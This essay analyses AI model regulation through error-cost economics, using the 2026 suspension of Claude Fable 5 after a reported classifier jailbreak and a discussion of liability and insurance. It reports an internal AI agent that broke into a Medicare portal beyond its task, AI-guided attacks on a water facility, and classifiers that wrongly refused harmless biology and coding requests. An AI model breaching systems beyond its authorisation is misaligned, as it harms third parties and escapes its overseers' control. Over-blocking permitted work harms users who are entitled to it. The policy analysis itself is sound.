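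For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best error rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which men often survive for many years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The usual standard was therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The exact numbers depend on the model's weighting of side effects against illness, but under any weighting a regulator should accept more risk from a product when people badly need it and have no substitute.

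The same reasoning suggests that the first AI model to find flaws in water-plant software should get a quicker and more tolerant review than a slightly more fluent chatbot, at least for release to the engineers who would use it. A rule that requires the same certainty for both is likely to be too strict for the useful model or too lax for the chatbot.

### Why regulators fear one error more

An FDA reviewer who approves a harmful drug can expect to see the victims on television and to explain the decision to Congress. If the reviewer delays a good drug, some patients die of their disease, and their families seldom know that it could have saved them. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey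 received a presidential medal for delaying thalidomide, but few people would have heard of the delay if the drug had turned out to be harmless.

Patients can make a regulator less cautious when they know what they are missing. In the late 1980s people with AIDS, who followed the research closely, protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made it easier to get experimental drugs early. So a regulator's caution depends on who can see what is lost when it approves too little.

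An AI regulator could face more balanced pressure, because customers can read about a delayed model's test scores and its developer can afford to advertise what they are missing. This mainly helps incumbents, since a new company with no product yet has no customers to complain. A regulator that responds to public pressure might review a famous company's model before an equally safe one from an unknown company.

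### Where models differ from medicines

The FDA can spend months reviewing a drug because the molecule will be the same in ten years. It aims to decide ordinary applications in about ten months and priority ones in six. A frontier model that waited ten months could be out of date by the time it went on sale. Developers also change their models after release, so a licensing law has to specify which changes need a new review. Reviewing every small update would delay security fixes, but reviewing only new training runs could let a developer add a dangerous ability to an approved model without another review. The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator 180 days to define a "substantial" modification.

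The delay stays the same even when updates are frequent. If a developer finishes an improvement every two months and each one waits 45 days, users are always 45 days behind. But the authority has to carry out six reviews a year for that developer, and would have to carry out 120 a year for 20 such developers, many of them for models that differ only slightly.

A drug company needs factories and shipments to reach more patients, so harm from a new drug tends to build up slowly enough for doctors to notice. An AI developer can offer a model to millions of people on the first day. It can also withdraw the model within minutes if the model runs on the developer's own computers, much faster than pharmacies can return a drug. A power to block after release is therefore more useful for models run this way than for medicines, if someone notices the harm early. This power is of little use against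 an attacker who needs the model only once.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, which is the most important difference. The person who takes a drug also bears most of its risk, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a water plant harms strangers. Finding the best error rate for a model would require averaging benefits and harms across programmers, patients, students and criminals. Conditional approval is one solution, because the authority can estimate benefits and harms for a known group, such as water engineers, even if it cannot do so for everyone. The drug evidence therefore supports approval by type of user or capability better than a single decision on the whole model.

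### What a 45-day delay costs

Users who wait 45 days for a new model keep the models they already have, so they lose only the improvement. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth about $97bn to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. Suppose a new model would make the service 10 per cent more valuable to all of them. A delay then costs:

$97bn × 0.10 × 45/365 ≈ $1.2bn

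Counting the whole value of AI during those 45 days would give $12bn and overstate the loss tenfold. But the 2024 estimate is out of date and covers only one country. If users worldwide now gain ten times as much, the lost improvement alone is worth about $12bn. If only a third of the 2024 users would have switched to the new model, it is worth $0.4bn. The developer's lost profit adds to these figures, except for the part that rivals gain. The delay costs less if the developer would have spent some of that time on tests anyway.

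Suppose that the review catches half of all dangerous models and that each one would have caused $200bn of harm. A delay that costs $1.2bn is then worthwhile if the model is more than 1.2 per cent likely to be dangerous. If the delay costs $12bn, the probability must be above 12 per cent, and if it costs $0.4bn, above 0.4 per cent. A compulsory 45-day wait is therefore easy to justify for a model that adds little to what people already have but shows signs of a dangerous ability, and much harder to justify for a large improvement with no such signs.

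A 45-day review can harm a new developer far more than an established one. An incumbent with $10bn in yearly revenue, which a new model would raise by 10 per cent, would lose about $123m in sales during the review, or 1.2 per cent of its revenue for the year. Its older models would keep selling. An entrant that has just trained its first frontier model might have $150m left and spend $60m a month on staff and computers. Without income, it would run out of money in 75 days, so it would have only 30 days of funding left after the review.

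If the entrant's model is about as good as those already on sale, and no cheaper, a delay barely hurts users but could put the entrant out of business. A cost estimate that counts only what users lose from the delay would leave out the entrant's loss, as well as the lower prices its competition might have brought later if it had survived.

A right of appeal does not help a company that closes before the hearing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a 90-day final order could follow a 45-day provisional one. The entrant in this example would run out of money 30 days into the final order, even if it later won its appeal. The authority could prevent much of this harm by starting its tests before training ends, so that its review overlaps with the developer's own. If 30 of the 45 days overlapped, the entrant would spend $30m waiting instead of $90m, and the testers would have just as long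 to look for the danger.

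## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off public access to a frontier model three days after its release, without a licensing law and without first going to court. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

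Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the fullest account of the next few days. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud supplier, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and had got the model to do security work that the classifiers were supposed to block. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to the same source, they gave it 90 minutes to do so.

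The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

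On 26 June the government allowed a small group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for a little over three days before losing access for nearly 19.

### The government's reasons

The government has not published the directive, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, notes that its legal basis is also unstated. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government's reasons are therefore known mainly from one adviser's public posts and from officials who spoke anonymously.

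The adviser, David Sacks, co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barriers between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could not credibly call a way of operating one minor. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that senior officials also described the order as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have been issued if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw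 or pause access.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it. Gizmodo, citing the Washington Post, adds that some weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that about 50 organisations officials did not know about already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration thought had ties to China. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

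These two concerns call for different restrictions. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order as written left Americans free to use the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that officials feared the jailbreak would unlock. A ban on foreign nationals fits the suspicion about China better, although it also shut out allies and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Officials may simply have used the fastest legal tool they had.

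Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the Pentagon's own break with the company: "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Sacks denied any connection. Hostility to Anthropic would be a reason to check the officials' claims carefully, but it would not affect whether the model was dangerous.

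### Whether it was a false alarm

As its main evidence, Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon. Fable 5 also showed how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from this particular use of the jailbreak.

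Several outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. According to a Fortune report of 15 June (Kahn, 2026), about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook head of security who organised the letter, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. These views carry weight because these people defend networks for a living. However, Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, and the letter's signatories may not all have examined the evidence.

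Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its own tests need outside confirmation. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but a published CAISI report would be far better evidence than Anthropic's summary. Amazon's warning is more credible than a rival's would be, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly.

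The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, not what a patient attacker might have achieved with the same method or an unreported one. Anthropic says no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expects somebody to find one eventually.

On the public evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 was probably a false alarm with respect to the reported jailbreak. The suspicion about China remains unresolved, and it matters more for Mythos 5. Whether officials acted reasonably is a separate question, as it was with saccharin. On Friday afternoon they had a warning from a large, well-informed company and calls from at least five others, and the developer had spent months describing the underlying model as dangerous. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the security researcher Peter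 Girnus said of the developer in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The warning was weaker evidence than it looked. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. If so, people will find one in almost any model, harmless or dangerous, so finding one should hardly change the estimated risk. The evidence would have been much stronger if the jailbreak had unlocked something no other public model could do. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models by Friday evening, but no public account shows government testers doing so before the letter went out.

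The expected-cost rule gives a rough idea of how much risk would have justified the order. Under the assumptions of the 45-day example, 19 days without the new model cost American users about $0.5bn. That is probably too high for Fable 5, since the example counts every American who uses AI, and many of them rely on other companies' models. At that cost, the suspension was worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.25 per cent chance of preventing a $200bn disaster, or more than about a 50 per cent chance of preventing $1bn of damage. But it could prevent only the harm that attackers would have done in those 19 days, or later with a method that the new classifier blocks.

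Given these numbers, a pause of a few days to run the comparison would have been easy to defend. Like the FDA's hesitation over irradiated food, the longer suspension became harder to justify as evidence accumulated, in this case that weaker models could do the same work. The government also had milder options, such as setting a deadline for a repair while Anthropic watched for misuse. Sacks says the government offered Anthropic the chance to make a repair and Anthropic refused. The company's source says Anthropic heard only of an unspecified threat and a 90-minute deadline. Notes of Friday's calls would show which account is closer to the truth.

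Judging whether the suspension was a false alarm would require the government to publish Amazon's report and let an independent laboratory test how far the jailbreak went. The government would also need to show what it knew about the China-linked group, and whether that group had gained access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 or an earlier version. Anthropic's records of customer activity between 9 and 12 June could reveal actual misuse, but some may no longer exist because the company required only 30 days' retention. The absence of a disaster since 1 July does not settle the question, because the model came back with a different classifier.

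### A scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners so that companies and governments could at least agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's published early draft rates jailbreaks on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating is based on the total of the scores on four criteria, which the table applies to Amazon's finding using the public accounts.

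| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | None, according to Anthropic; serious, according to Sacks |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI | Fairly high, since Moussouris found the method simple |
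| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the method | High once the press had reported it |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however simple and well known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would get this rating, the lowest on the scale. If the jailbreak gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, it could rank near the top. The scale would have focused both sides on how much capability the jailbreak added, which testers could determine within days, though it would not have ended the June dispute.

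The draft favours caution by letting reviewers raise the calculated rating but never lower it, but its scoring becomes more lenient with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but today the same behaviour would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower score makes sense when defenders have repaired the flaw, but less sense if a dozen public models can attack a water plant that is still unprotected. An attacker gains little from one more model in that case, but the danger remains.

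The scale also measures only the danger of leaving a jailbreak unfixed. An official deciding whether to suspend a model needs to know both that danger and the harm the suspension would do.

### Who bore the cost

Anthropic has not published a figure for its losses from the suspension. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus, lists the June order among the government actions that could harm the business, but gives no figure for its cost. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports a profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. The suspension did not directly cause that change, because it fell in the profitable quarter and Fable 5 came back on the first day of the next one. Third-quarter revenue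 was $17.0bn, or about $185m a day. If the suspension had cost Anthropic as much as a tenth of that daily revenue for 19 days, the loss would have been about $350m, or 2 per cent of a quarter's revenue.

Investors' reactions give only weak evidence. A contract that tracked Anthropic's value before its shares were listed fell by 3.7 per cent, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. At Anthropic's latest valuation of $965bn, that would be a loss of about $36bn. But investors held only about $8.6m of these contracts, so a few traders could have moved the price. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecasts of revenue and value. It cut the low end of its valuation range from $750bn to $627bn, then raised it to about $720bn once the government lifted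 the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

A new company would have suffered much more. The entrant in the 45-day example would have spent about $38m of its last $150m while its only model was off the market. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.8, and FutureSearch notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order did not cover.

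Customers also kept those older models, and prices give a rough idea of what they lost. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and $25 for Opus. Customers who chose Fable 5 must have valued it at least $25 more per million tokens than Opus, but nobody has published how many tokens they would have bought. The number of people affected is also unclear. Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", while The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* put its users at 18 to 30 million.

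Firms that had built products on the models also faced new legal work. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, warned that if a company's software automatically sends requests to a controlled model, the company may need its own checks to keep foreign staff and contractors from using it. A multinational can pay lawyers to handle this, but a ten-person start-up might drop the model instead. Neither is likely to recover its losses from Anthropic. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI policy, a government order can cut customers off from a model at any time without notice, and their contracts usually give them no remedy.

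The effects abroad are known mainly from politicians. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that users can be cut off from infrastructure that others control. Nobody has measured what these users lost during the 19-day suspension. A larger loss may come later if foreign governments fund weaker domestic models because they no longer trust American ones.

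The order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they were building. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would lead many Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories. That is plausible, but no figures on departures have appeared.

The loss to cyber defenders is the hardest to judge, because the main argument against the suspension was that other models could find the same flaws. If so, defenders could use those models for the 19 days and lost little. Mythos 5's partners probably lost more during their two weeks without it, since Mythos could link several flaws into a complete attack and so show defenders which ones to repair first. Critics of the suspension can fairly say that it withheld this ability from defenders, but not if they also claim that Mythos offered nothing special.

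### Whether rivals gained

OpenAI, Google and others could keep selling their models while Fable 5 was off the market. An administration official told Axios that those models were not a threat to national security because none had reached the level of Mythos. Some customers presumably switched, but no published figures show how many, or whether they stayed.

OpenAI's advantage was soon limited. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers, each approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not think the model had crossed its own risk threshold and did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. If the model was as safe as OpenAI thought, the restriction was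 a second false alarm, although much less disruptive than a recall because nobody yet depended on the model.

The approved customers gained a few weeks' lead over competitors that had to wait. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". Firms with good connections in Washington also had an advantage over new entrants, which would struggle to get the same attention from officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release directly with the Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to the capital within a day or two of the order.

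Chinese developers may have gained the most. A foreign customer who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government decides, and according to the open letter, Kimi 2.7 could already do work similar to what Amazon had described. This is an inference from incentives, since nobody has linked any change in downloads to the suspension.

The order may also have discouraged AI companies from being open with the government, a risk that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned about. If disclosing a narrow flaw may shut down a product within a day, a company has a reason to look less hard for flaws or to keep quiet about them, and officials will miss more dangers.

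### A stricter filter and more wrongful blocks

The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic changed the error rate of its classifiers. Like a regulator, a classifier raises false alarms and misses dangers, but it judges single requests instead of whole models. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

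The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would only make the model less useful for defence. She was right that it would have a drawback, but the high block rate suggests that it also achieved something.

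Even a small increase in false alarms can be expensive. In a hypothetical example, users send 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1 per cent of them. If each of those 100,000 blocks wastes five minutes of a programmer's time, at the $91.14 an hour that California's economists assumed, the cost is about $760,000 a day, or $277m a year. Within two years, the total would exceed the suspension's estimated cost of $0.5bn. Users would bear nearly all of it, and it would attract far less attention than a model being shut off on a Friday night.

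No published test compares the old and new classifiers on the same harmless requests. Most existing results concern biology and medicine, where false alarms began before the suspension. In launch week, a tester who publishes as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, but a classifier that blocks high-school biology more often than virology is not measuring danger well. The Register reported that a disease researcher at the Gates Foundation could not say "hello" without the system switching to a weaker model.

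The software engineer Addy Osmani still ran into such blocks after the model returned. His *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* lists a question about nicotine withdrawal, a calculator for clinical trial data and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. He guessed that the export review had made the filter more sensitive. That may be true for coding, but it does not explain the biology blocks, since Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

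Patients and doctors had the most to lose. In July, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model on 1,122 rare-disease questions, and the model refused 1,115 (99.4 per cent). According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests. But the test used the programming interface, and none of the 1,945 requests refused across all the benchmarks went to another model. Some users whose requests were wrongly blocked therefore got a slightly worse answer, while others got none. Those who got none probably included many small firms building medical tools on the interface.

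Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. If the classifier still catches as many dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it generally does, the retraining made it better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones (a higher d′) and did not just loosen the cutoff. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic defends this restriction because a misused model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it has promised separate access for vetted researchers.

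There is no comparable figure for coding. On a later help page, Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce wrongful blocks on both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Security researchers can meanwhile use other companies' models. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile software, safety blocks affected 42.4 per cent of runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and none with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since attackers look for the same flaws. But if a rival's model will do the work, a block delays Anthropic's customers and does little to stop an attacker.

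## Who pays when a dangerous system is let through

The suspension of Fable 5 immediately cost Anthropic and its customers money. If the government had left a dangerous model on sale, most of the harm might have fallen on people who had never used it, and the developer might have paid for very little of it.

If an attacker uses a developer's model to disable a town's water plant, the town bears a loss that economists call an externality, a cost that a business imposes on people who have no part in its dealings.

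The town can sue, but it has to prove what caused the harm. The attacker may have used several models along with ordinary hacking tools, and the developer holds many of the records that would show which one mattered. The developer can also argue that the attacker could have used another model, or blame the business that put the model into a product. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their models, depending partly on where the harmful input came from. That is fair in principle, but it lets each defendant blame another.

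A victim who proves their whole case may still go unpaid, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and its shareholders do not have to make up the difference. A firm that cannot pay for the worst accident it might cause also has too little reason to prevent it, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

### A $1bn firm that risks $50bn of harm

In an invented example, a developer worth $1bn is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50bn of harm to outsiders. A safety programme costing $100m would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The programme reduces the expected harm from $500m to $50m, so it is well worth its cost to society. The firm sees it differently, because the most it can lose is $1bn:

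most the firm will spend on safety = fall in the probability of an accident × the smaller of its assets and the harm

For this firm that is 0.009 × $1bn, or $9m. It would refuse to spend $100m on a programme worth $450m to everyone else, and its incentive to take care is 2 per cent of what it should be. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the $9m would drop to $4.5m. The entrant in the licensing example, with $150m left, would spend no more than $1.35m.

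The decision to release the model is distorted too. Suppose the firm expects a profit of $200m, and its users would gain another $100m beyond what they pay. The release is a bad bet for society, which stands to gain $300m and lose $500m. But the firm compares its $200m profit with an expected legal bill of $10m and releases the model.

The firm would buy the $100m programme even if it had only a little over $11bn to lose, rather than the full $50bn, since 0.009 × $11.1bn is about $100m. The largest developers are worth far more than that, so the threat of paying for a $50bn accident should influence them. However, much of a company's market value depends on expected profits, which could collapse after the accident. The calculation also leaves out managers' consciences and their fear of prison, both of which may matter more than the legal bill.

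### The Medicare breach

Most AI developers worked under fairly permissive rules in 2026, so the year's incidents give some idea of who bears the harm under such rules. The best-documented incident began in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

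OpenAI had asked an internal agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server.

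Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the OpenAI agent that breached Medicare may also have compromised three other government systems. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information, so the known harm was small, probably too small to call the agent a missed danger. Australian taxpayers paid for the investigation and repairs, at least at first. OpenAI's records show that its agent was the intruder, which makes this an unusually clear case of harm caused by AI, although the breach also required a flaw in the government's software.

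The government was angrier about the silence that followed. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of training and test runs, had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

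Pre-release approval would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. Tests before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, might have helped if they had covered agents with their safeguards removed. A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August, Australia would have known 26 days earlier, but still eight weeks after the agent's visit. To find out sooner, OpenAI needed to monitor its agents as they worked.

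Australia has chosen to start with reporting. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes plans for compulsory reports and a new regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that included options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could give developers a reason to monitor their agents, whereas a duty to report known incidents does not.

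### Attacks by criminals

Criminals also use AI deliberately, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The organisations attacked and the people who rely on them normally bear the cost themselves or pass it to an insurer, while the models' developers face no obvious cost.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't show how many would have happened without AI, since criminals may use it only to do familiar things faster. Checks on buyers of access to closed models could stop some attackers, but not those using open-weight models. If ordinary security practice would have stopped an attack, the victim could have prevented it most cheaply, and a rule that made developers pay for all the damage could give victims less reason to protect themselves.

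Official counts of data breaches, such as Japan's, are even weaker evidence about AI. They do not show which tools the attackers used, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. The breached organisations pay for the repairs, and the people whose data leaked bear the risk of fraud. Nobody can say which AI rule would have prevented a breach unless they know which model, if any, was involved.

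*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on a US Senate hearing, describes a case similar to the invented water plant. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos testified that an AI model had guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where they tried more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials.

These incidents show that developers can fail to notice what their own agents are doing, and that much of the damage falls on outsiders. But no one can estimate the probability of catastrophe from them, and a longer list of data breaches would not settle the experts' disagreement about the risk of extinction. If 300 models have caused no catastrophe, the true chance per model could still be as high as 1 per cent, because at that rate 300 models in a row would cause no catastrophe about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes the next model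 is like the last 300, but it will probably be more capable.

### Returning the cost to the developer

Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so victims don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done. That is difficult to prove when methods change every few months.

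The $1bn firm, though, would have far too little reason to spend $100m on care under either rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care owes nothing, so care would save it the whole $10m it could otherwise expect to pay. Under strict liability, it would still owe damages if an accident happened despite the programme, so care would save it only $9m. Shavell showed that this difference can give a firm with few assets slightly more reason to be careful under negligence.

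Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so he calls this risk uninsurable. Under his proposal, courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had been running such a risk. Courts now usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

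Suppose the invented model also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $10m accident through the same fault. The firm could never pay for $49bn of the catastrophe's damage, which at a 1 per cent chance is an expected loss of $490m. To charge the firm for all of that, a court would have to add $2.45bn to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a one in five chance of happening. The firm couldn't pay that either. But a 20 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $200m, and if the safety programme also made the smaller accident ten times less likely, it would cut that loss by about $180m. Punitive damages could therefore give the firm a reason to buy the programme, even though the court could never collect the full amount.

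American law makes such awards difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and $2.45bn is 245 times the $10m in compensation. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely, and an estimate that was too high would itself be an especially expensive false alarm. The method also fails completely if the first accident is the catastrophe.

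The table compares these remedies with compulsory insurance and an industry fund.

| Remedy | Most the $1bn firm would spend on safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10m | Victims must prove carelessness |
| Strict liability | $9m | The firm still cannot pay more than $1bn |
| Punitive damages after a smaller accident | about $180m | There may be no smaller accident |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $50bn | $450m | Insurers may refuse to sell it |
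| Industry fund with the same fee for every member | $9m | Careful firms subsidise careless ones |
| Industry fund with fees based on risk | $450m | Somebody has to measure the risk |

Insurance gives the firm the right incentive only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. An insurer that charged the expected loss would charge $500m without the safety programme and $50m with it, so the firm would buy the programme. The insurer would then act as a private regulator with its own money at stake. If the insurer charged the same price either way, the firm would have no more reason to be careful than it had without insurance, but the victims would at least be paid.

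### Insurers back away

Insurers have been trying to cover less AI risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A few specialist insurers, however, began to sell policies that cover AI failures.

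The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and they shift the loss from the insurer to the business or its victims. Insurers worry more about thousands of claims arriving together than about any single claim. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1m in a year. If the losses are independent, total claims will almost always be between $70m and $130m, and an insurer can plan for that. If all 10,000 depend on one model that has a 1 per cent chance of failing for everyone at once, the expected loss is still $100m, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of a $10bn bill.

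A law that required full insurance could therefore amount to a ban if nobody offered it. The nuclear industry solved this problem by combining insurance, shared liability and a cap. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $160m per reactor, which brings the total to about $16bn. Congress decides what to do about any losses beyond that. Cristian Trout proposed a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), with compulsory insurance and strict but limited liability for frontier developers.

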